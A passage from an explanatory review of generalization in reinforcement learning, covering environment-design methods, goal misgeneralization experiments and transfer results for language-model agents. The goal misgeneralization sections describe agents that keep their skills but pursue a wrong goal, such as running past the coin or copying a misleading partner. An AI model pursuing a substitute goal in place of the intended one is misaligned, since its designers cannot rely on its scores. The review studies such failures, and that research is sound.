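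This rule significantly improved test returns in 10 of the 16 Procgen games, but the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the original method has no guarantee like PAIRED's. The paper shows how to get one by training the agent only on replayed levels and using new random levels only to find candidates for replay.

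Replay can only pick from levels that the generator happens to produce, but another method, ACCEL, edits them. As *TRACED* (2025) describes it, ACCEL makes small edits to levels with high estimated regret, such as changing the blocks in a grid maze. It then estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels and keeps the most promising ones, so complicated levels can develop over many edits.

### Hand-designed mazes and later checks

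Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes that its adversary hadn't built. The agents could see only a small area around them and had to remember where they had been. All methods did well on simple layouts, but their results differed clearly on the two hardest hand-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved (%) | Maze solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0 | 0 |
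| Lowest return (minimax) | 10 | 0 |
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs. The adversary had no information about what a maze looks like, but the levels it built often resembled mazes from the protagonist's view. Still, each column measures performance on a single maze, so the results are weak evidence about performance on hand-designed mazes in general.

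In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) criticized such tests for relying on an arbitrary set of levels, and questioned the regret estimates behind newer methods. They sampled 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One common regret estimate correlated only weakly with success rate, and not at all with whether a level was at the edge of the agent's ability. Another was high for many levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the agent's value estimates cause these problems, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

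They proposed measuring success directly. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

p × (1 − p),

which is 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Their method periodically tries out the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. By default, half of the training levels then come from this set and half are random. It works only for games with a clear success or failure, and it needs a fast simulator for all the extra attempts.

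The regret-based methods looked much less impressive when Rutherford and colleagues compared them with plain domain randomization. In JaxNav with several robots, replay and level editing did no better than domain randomization. With one robot, every method had a similar average success rate over the whole distribution of levels. Most methods also performed about equally well on hand-designed grid mazes. In Dennis and colleagues' earlier experiments, however, randomly trained agents failed completely on the hardest mazes. The benefit of choosing levels therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, the test mazes and how the random training is done.

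Regret itself was a better basis for selecting levels than the estimates of it. When Rutherford and colleagues selected training levels by the agent's failure rate, using only levels they knew to be solvable, the results matched those of their own method. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same rule did badly because it favoured impossible ones.

They recommend looking at an agent's worst results instead of relying on hand-designed levels. They sample 10,000 solvable levels, have the agent play each one ten times, and select a small percentage with the lowest success rates. The agent then replays these levels, and only the new attempts count, because some of the levels will have been selected through bad luck. On this test, agents that trained on learnable levels did clearly better than the others. The test can reveal rare failures that an average would hide, but it can't replace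 testing on levels from another source, because its levels are randomly sampled from the same space as the training levels.

Researchers have since tried to improve both the regret estimates and the levels. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) combines regret with a measure of how new a level is to the agent. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) introduces a new regret estimate and a new way to build levels, which improved on all the earlier methods in larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies replay and level editing to a different problem, agents that learn the wrong goal.

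Güzel and colleagues use level replay inside their learned simulation of Procgen games. Their method stores a starting image and the number of steps to simulate, rather than a seed. Half the time it replays a stored start, preferring those where the outcome was better than the agent predicted. Testing in the real game is also a change of source, although the test levels still come from Procgen's own generator.

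### What usually stays the same

A human-made Zelda level has the same objects, controls and scoring as a generated one. Packer and colleagues changed the physics but not the goals or rewards. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 vary the starting state, which includes the layout, and 29 vary the appearance. Only 20 vary the reward, and 19 vary the dynamics. Varying the reward is awkward because the agent usually needs some indication of its current goal. Without it, no single policy could succeed in every version. Only one of the 55, the robot simulation CausalWorld, made it easy to test all four kinds of change together. Text games built with TextWorld could also vary all four, but designing a meaningful test would take considerable work.

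The survey leaves out changes in the behaviour of other learning agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which selects both opponents and levels for two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of levels where the student agent has high estimated regret. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately can miss the hardest pair, since an opponent may be hard to beat only on certain levels. The tests used human-designed arenas in a laser-tag game and Formula 1 tracks in a racing game.

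Samvelyan also describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The search repeatedly alters the starting situation, compares TiZero's results with those of other policies, and keeps the situations where TiZero does worst relative to them, some of which involve the offside rule. A search like this can find failures that random seeds and human designers would probably miss, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen in ordinary matches. The rules, controls and scoring were again the same as in training.

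## Wrong goals that new levels from the same generator cannot reveal

An agent can fail a test with the same rules, controls and scoring as its training because it learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. If the two occur together in every level a generator can make, testing on new seeds cannot reveal the mistake. The standard example is CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right end of the level.

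### Why more seeds don't help

Suppose policy A heads for the coin and policy B heads for the right end, and both are equally good at dodging enemies and jumping over lava. In every level that CoinRun's generator can build, they earn the same reward. In the notation used earlier,

R(A, c) = R(B, c) for every seed c, so J(A; C) = J(B; C) for every set of seeds C.

The two policies therefore have the same training return, held-out return and generalization gap, and testing them on more levels from the same generator would not reveal a difference. The same is true of any two policies that differ only in how they would respond to a change in a feature that the generator never varies.

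A regularity with rare exceptions is almost as hard to notice as one with none. If one level in 1,000 had its coin somewhere else and policy B always missed it there, B's completion rate would be only 0.1 percentage points lower than A's.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but conflict sharply in some other situation, training can produce an agent that is capable everywhere but pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which has to be measured by training agents and testing them on levels where the coin has been moved.

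### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, enough to close the usual generalization gap. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

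An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes by chance. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so they may not have ignored it entirely. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past the coin far less often, and a larger share of such levels reduced these misses further.

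Ordinary levels also can't distinguish the goal of running right from the goal of running to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there. However, its value estimate was highest when it was touching the wall. Across a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin did not discernibly change that estimate. The policy and the value estimate had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they came from the same training run and shared most of a network.

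Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten training-run seeds. They drew training levels from the first 100 million level seeds, and the agents still ran to the end of the level. The agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they hit it only by accident.

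Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. This small change in coin placement reduced the problem more than training on 100 million ordinary levels did.

### Corners, colours and keys

Correcting the wrong goal took more varied training levels in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports a similar bias towards position, which feedback from a language model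 could not correct when the region was small.

In another maze experiment, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was no longer a clue. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

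Later evidence is against a general rule that agents favour colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Some of the original preference may therefore have come from which object was visible. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it and its variants.

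Most agents in the simpler maze still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store colour. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line well, so it goes for the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects, and its choice may look like a preference for shape.

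The channel an agent learned to use depended on its training seed. On black backgrounds, roughly half of 100 agents with identical training settings preferred red lines and the other half preferred green lines. Of another 512 agents trained on white lines, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only one agent could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on the seed.

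In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. They gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so two agents could do equally well at their latest task but behave differently elsewhere because of their earlier training.

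In Langosco and colleagues' last game, the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening chests gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

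### Competence without the intended goal

An agent on an unfamiliar level may cross the lava but go past the coin to reach the wall. It has kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure that Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. This can do more damage than a failure of competence, such as falling into the lava, as one of Shah and colleagues' examples illustrates.

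In that example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner often demonstrated that order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, kept incurring penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

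To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a level:

p_agt(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over many possible goals, if the agent pursues one of them;

p_dev(τ) = the probability of τ, averaged over many simple rules, if the agent merely follows one of them.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low but its path τ is easier to explain by some goal than by a reflex, meaning that p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

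They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were squares to reach and the simple rules depended only on the kind of square in front of the agent. The calculated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. The researchers had scripted these paths to be clear examples, so this was an easy test. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that choosing a sensible range of possible goals is hard. The definition also sets no threshold for a "low" reward. In the game experiments, they instead proposed a likely goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

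Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task there with a little extra tuning. It isn't obvious that CoinRun agents meet this condition. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it seemed unsure. The agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it came across the coin on the way.

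They then trained a separate network to decide when to ask. Given the raw image, it asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. Given the agent's internal features instead, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. But they used features from near the end of the network, and Hilton and colleagues had found coin detectors in their own CoinRun network. Earlier layers may contain information about the coin that is lost by the end because it isn't useful in training.

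### Correcting the CoinRun agent

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to repair an agent that had trained only on ordinary levels. The agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, for 50 steps each, and recorded the images without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that fitted "reach the right end" and one that fitted "get the coin". A person could choose between them by looking at one example image of each.

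The corrected agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version got no human answer and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. The table gives results on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Coins collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.5 |
| Standard agent | 59.1 |
| Prudent agent | 65.4 |
| Corrected agent | 71.7 |

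Armstrong and colleagues report that the corrected agent beat the baseline by 16.2 points, more than four times the standard agent's lead of 3.6. This ratio means little because the baseline is a script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It doesn't avoid monsters or lava, so its score reflects clumsy movement as well as not seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent's extra 3.6 points come only from avoiding obstacles and not getting stuck. If so, the ratio compares a change of goal with a difference in movement skill. A slightly better script could have made the ratio 10 or 100.

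The plain difference of 12.6 points between the corrected and standard agents is more informative. Part of it may come from the extra practice on the new kind of level, since no comparison agent got the same practice with a reward for reaching the end. But the corrected agent's goal seems to have changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the corrected agent went back for the coin. The small amount of retraining also suggests that CoinRun agents at least partly meet Shah and colleagues' condition.

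This wasn't a zero-shot test. The algorithm could separate the two goals only because it had images from levels that the original generator never makes, which is consistent with the argument about seeds.

### Training on the rare levels that matter

Sometimes the generator makes such levels, but very few. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for the substitute goal can do clearly worse on the true goal than the best policy. In the cheese maze, most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

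Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it may stop at the corner policy. An adversary that picks levels for high regret prevents distinguishing levels from being so rare, because it can choose distinguishing levels every time for as long as the agent ignores the cheese. The paper proves that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's average return is also within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same space.

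The experiments used three small grid games: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. In the first and third, agents trained by domain randomization pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. For cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 1% threshold depends on how the observations were designed. The researchers showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one, to push agents towards the dish. With one channel each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare.

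Level replay and ACCEL, the level-editing method, did better in most cases. When a corner-seeking mouse meets one of the rare levels with cheese elsewhere, its regret is high, so both methods keep returning to such levels. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. With exact regret values, ACCEL worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the dish game, at the lowest values of α, domain randomization achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

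The method fails when it has no distinguishing levels to amplify. ACCEL's agents learned the wrong goal when training included no such levels and edits couldn't create any. They learned the right goal when edits could move the cheese anywhere, but allowing those edits in effect added a second generator with fewer regularities.

Regret-based training can also fail because regret is hard to estimate. Exact values came from a program that solved every level, which isn't possible in most games. The practical estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level as the best possible return. In keys and chests, agents rarely got a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low, and ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization.

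### Did the agents do anything wrong?

The CoinRun agents arguably made no mistake. Nothing in their training indicated that the coin mattered and the right end didn't, and they earned nearly all the available reward. The argument is even stronger for the gem and the line, since a yellow gem is as reasonable a guess as a red line. Langosco and colleagues largely agree, writing that the reward in these games was underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable unless the algorithm's built-in biases happen to match what the designers wanted.

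This is a fair defence of the agents, but it also describes the problem for anyone who has to rely on a test score. People read a high CoinRun score as evidence that an agent has learned to collect coins, but it is equally good evidence that the agent has learned to run right. The agent will act the same way when the coin moves, whether it or its designer is to blame.

The objection also doesn't cover every case. When 1% of cheese mazes have the cheese outside the corner, the training data does specify the goal, yet agents trained with domain randomization still went to the corner. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting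 apples, even after the monsters were gone and although shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. An agent can therefore learn a different goal from the one its training data specifies, and only a test in which the two goals conflict can show by how much they differ.

### Finding the regularities in a generator

Researchers can start by reading the generator's code to find what it never varies. They can also generate many thousands of levels and record where the goal is, what surrounds it, how many objects of each kind there are and how long an episode lasts. Any quantity that stays constant, or that always changes together with the goal, could be the basis of a wrong goal. If a few seeds break the pattern, their levels can form a separate test set. With one exception per 1,000 levels, a million seeds would supply about 1,000 exceptions,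 and testing on these alone would keep an average over all levels from hiding the agent's failures.

A script that ignores the goal and follows the regularity is an easy next check. If it scores almost as well as a trained agent, the benchmark score doesn't show whether the agent learned the goal or the regularity. A low score is less conclusive, because the script may be bad at avoiding obstacles, as the script in Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was.

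When a regularity holds in every level the generator produces, researchers have to change the generator, preferably one feature at a time, to reveal a wrong goal based on that regularity. The results should separate episodes in which the agent reached the goal, the suspected substitute, or neither. A test with the goal made invisible shows how many successes were accidental. Researchers also need several training runs because of the colour results.

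*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree as the policy, which is easier for a person to inspect than a large neural network. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for its goal, which was always in the top right corner. Moving the goal and the lava confirmed this. However, the agent got stuck instead of heading directly for the old corner, so the failure may have been one of competence by Langosco and colleagues' definition. An agent can also rely on a regularity in another character's behaviour. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that gets the maximum score in a paddle game while relying on the position of the enemy's paddle, a shortcut that would fail if the enemy moved differently.

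No search through the features a generator keeps fixed can be complete, because every generator has countless such features and most of them will never matter. Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of fixed features cause an agent to pursue the wrong goal when they change. That fraction can't be estimated from the published examples, because researchers designed most of them to produce the failure.

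## Agents built on language models

The agents described so far started with random weights, so everything they learned came from their training levels. An agent built on a language model already has a rough idea of kitchens, online shops and many games from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks with many steps. Held-out tests are harder to interpret for these agents, because a task left out of reinforcement learning may still be familiar to the model from pretraining.

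### Tasks instead of levels

In a text environment, the agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action, such as "go to fridge 1". The closest thing to a level is a task instance, such as putting two knives in a drawer in one particular kitchen. The household simulator, with its rules and commands, corresponds to the game.

A common training algorithm is GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's return R with those of the whole group:

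advantage of an attempt = (R − the group's mean return) / the standard deviation of the group's returns.

If two of eight attempts succeed with a return of 1 and the rest get 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. If all eight fail, the returns don't show which attempt was better, so the model needs enough prior knowledge to succeed sometimes. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Its success rate in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first.

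A language model can often do something useful before reinforcement learning, so its score at that point is usually a better baseline than the score of a random agent.

Researchers can keep test tasks out of the reinforcement learning, but they often can't check whether the pretraining text contained them. Several of the environments below were public for years before the models appeared, so their code, task lists and worked solutions may have been in the pretraining data. Some exposure is harmless, since pretraining is meant to teach general knowledge, such as that food belongs in a fridge. But a model that recalls a test task's solution from pretraining has memorized it, and researchers can't detect this by changing the seeds used in reinforcement learning.

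### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. They used five environments:

- WebShop, where the agent buys a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, where it crafts items as in *Minecraft*
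- ALFWorld, where it does household chores
- BabyAI, where it moves through a grid world described in text

Each environment had separate training and test tasks (2,420 and 200 in ALFWorld, for instance), and the agents attempted every test task eight times.

Training on easy tasks mostly transferred well to hard ones. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often the 7B model succeeded before training. Training only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld, where training on hard tasks raised it to 94.6. SearchQA improved much less, from 10.4 to 21.1. Many of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the model hadn't yet learned the environment's commands, which easy tasks can teach just as well.

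Transfer to other environments was weak. The table gives the 7B model's test scores after training in a single environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
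| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the other four. The gap was largest when it trained on ALFWorld, where it gained 65.4 points, compared with 3.1 elsewhere. Testing only on held-out ALFWorld tasks would have shown excellent generalization and missed how little the agent had improved in the other environments.

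The best transfer, a gain of 18.5 points, was from SearchQA to WebShop, which both involve searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the entire shopping instruction into the search box, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details.

BabyAI training cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI provides the available actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on them. That dependence can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, though it also cut that model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. The results table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two models.

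### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept what it had learned in the first environment. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training in TextCraft alone. But sometimes it did worse in the second environment than a model trained only there. After training in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, it scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training in BabyAI alone.

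Training on a second environment added little improvement on the three environments still unseen. Averaged over all 20 pairs in their results, the gain on unseen environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after a single environment. The pairs differed widely. ALFWorld followed by SearchQA raised the unseen scores by 15 points, while ALFWorld followed by WebShop lowered them by 5, mainly because the BabyAI score fell from 67.0 to 49.7.

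The model did about equally well whether it trained in all five environments one after another or mixed together. Training in all five is useful for anyone who needs one agent for those environments, but it leaves none in the study for testing transfer. Zhu and colleagues' results showed that adding more environments isn't a reliable remedy either.

### Which environments do the least harm

Liu and colleagues studied what makes one training environment better than another when it isn't known where the agent will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three training runs per environment. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck.

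The table shows success rates in percent for the model that had learned from demonstrations. It also gives the two properties that best matched the results: average observation length and average steps per attempt, counting failures as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Characters | Steps | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |
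| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Training lowered each agent's score in every environment other than the one it trained in, though Xi and colleagues found small average gains with different models and settings. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban lowered the other scores least overall. ALFWorld has rooms and objects to handle, which makes it much more like SciWorld than Sokoban is, but the SciWorld score fell to 10.0 after training in ALFWorld and only to 13.0 after training in Sokoban.

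Liu and colleagues suggest that agents learn to pick out what matters when observations are long, and learn to plan when tasks are long. ALFWorld's observations are short, and WebShop needs little planning. Sokoban has both long observations and long tasks, which would explain why an abstract puzzle gave better results than a realistic household. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive, which is fair because it covers only four environments and they chose the two properties after seeing the results. The measures are also crude. Much of a Sokoban observation is rules and a list of wall coordinates. Task length is measured in steps, and because each failure counts as 50 steps, it depends heavily on how often the starting model failed.

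A simpler explanation is that the ALFWorld agent lost more in other environments because it had learned more in its own. To check, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68 points in Sokoban, more than the 61 the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent still scored higher in WebShop (36.9 against 30.5), but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's 10.0. The study's most striking result, that training on a box puzzle left an agent better at laboratory tasks than training on a household game did, therefore depends on stopping the Sokoban training early.

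The demonstrations covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, and they helped the model keep its performance in those environments when it trained on others. After training on Sokoban, the model with demonstrations fell from 38.3 to 34.0 points in WebShop, while a version without them fell from 34.4 to 15.0. The demonstrations did not cover Sokoban, where training on WebShop lowered the score of the model with demonstrations by 5 points but did not lower the other version's score.

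Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped the agent keep its other abilities. Without this step, the agent trained on ALFWorld scored 1.0 on WebShop instead of 30.5, although it still gained 51 points on ALFWorld. An agent can apparently learn household tasks without written reasoning, but what it learns that way does not transfer to shopping tasks.

### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues then made the observations longer without changing the tasks. In ALFWorld, their randomization works like this:

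1. Choose at random, with a probability of 50%, whether to alter a given attempt at a task.
2. For an altered attempt, pick an object such as a mug or a towel, and give it a number that no similar object in the room already has.
3. Pick a harmless description, such as "covered in dust".
4. Put both into a ready-made sentence and insert it at a random point in the observation.
5. Add more sentences until the text budget runs out. At an estimated 12 tokens (word pieces) per sentence, a budget of 120 tokens allows ten sentences.

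WebShop pages get advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban boards get objects the player can't reach, such as a leaking pipe beyond the wall. The goal, rules and rewards stay the same. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the amount of added text until success in the training environment clearly drops, because too little has no effect and too much makes the task hard to learn.

The next table averages the success rates in the three environments where each agent did not train.

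| Trained in | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text improved these scores by 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7% in relative terms. It undid nearly all of the harm for WebShop, but only about a sixth for ALFWorld. The added text had little effect on performance in the agents' own training environments, where the ALFWorld agent gained 57 points instead of 61 and the Sokoban agent did slightly better than without it.

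Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer observations help. But the extra sentences make observations both longer and more varied, and the variation alone might explain the benefit. Lee and colleagues' random layer added irrelevant variety without adding information, and it still helped CoinRun agents handle new backgrounds. Adding the same paragraph to every observation would help separate the two explanations.

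### Larger puzzles and other games

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how familiar an environment's text is to a model using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is effectively choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights had a perplexity of 164 on Sokoban boards written as rows of symbols, far worse than random guessing among the seven possible values of each square. Its perplexity was between 6 and 12 on ALFWorld and WebShop, which use ordinary language. Perplexity on these boards measures familiarity with the way they are written, not whether the model's training text included descriptions of the game.

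Reinforcement learning worked badly when the text was unfamiliar to the model. With training, the 1.5B model's success rate on a single Sokoban attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. It became more reliable on some puzzles but stopped solving others. Adding the coordinates of the player, box and target in words lowered the perplexity to about 20, and the trained model then solved 52.7% of puzzles on a single attempt. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful progress in Sokoban until they replaced the grid of symbols with coordinates.

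Chen and colleagues did even better by adding a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model played the game, described each board and predicted the next one, then learned from its own text with the true boards filled in. After this stage and the usual reinforcement learning, it solved 59.8% of puzzles on a 6 by 6 board with one box.

An agent trained on the small puzzles solved 0.9% of those on a 10 by 10 board with two boxes. Chen and colleagues count this as generalization to harder puzzles because a baseline solved 0.1%. With eight attempts per puzzle, the figures were 3.1% and 0.8%. The agent may have learned something that carries over, but it lost nearly all of its ability on the harder puzzles. Xi and colleagues' transfer from easy to hard tasks looks much better, partly because their hard tasks came from the same collection as the easy ones.

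Training in Sokoban did not improve the agent's success rate in FrozenLake, where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. The trained agent succeeded in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 17.2% for the baseline. One might have expected some transfer, since both games use small grids and four directions of movement.

### Generated reasoning tasks

Tasks outside games can also be generated procedurally. A program draws random numbers or symbols, builds a question from them, and checks the model's answer. For example, it might ask the model to sort 30 numbers in ascending order and give a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Reasoning Gym is an open-source library of such generators. Researchers can train on some seeds and test on others, test on harder tasks (such as longer lists), or keep entire types of task out of training.

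Generating levels from new seeds makes it very unlikely that the model saw those exact levels during pretraining. For example, a list of 30 random three-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in any text. But pretraining data includes many explanations of sorting, so a good score on new lists doesn't show whether the model learned the procedure from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Testing the model on the same lists before and after reinforcement learning shows how much that training improved its score.

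As with game levels, generating new puzzles protects less against overfitting when the generator can produce little variety. A 4 by 4 Sudoku has only 288 possible completed grids. An agent that practises on thousands of random puzzles will probably meet nearly all of them, so most "new" puzzles will have a solution it has already produced.

### Holding out whole games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, keeps whole games secret, not just levels. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. According to *VISTA* (2026), each game has several levels that share its mechanics but add new objects or constraints. The agent therefore has to work out the rules in early levels and apply them in later ones. The test is zero-shot in that the model's weights don't change, but the agent can learn a lot from the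 record of its own moves.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent earns 100% on a level if it matches the human baseline, less if it uses more actions, and nothing if it doesn't finish, so a 50% score doesn't mean that it finished half the levels.

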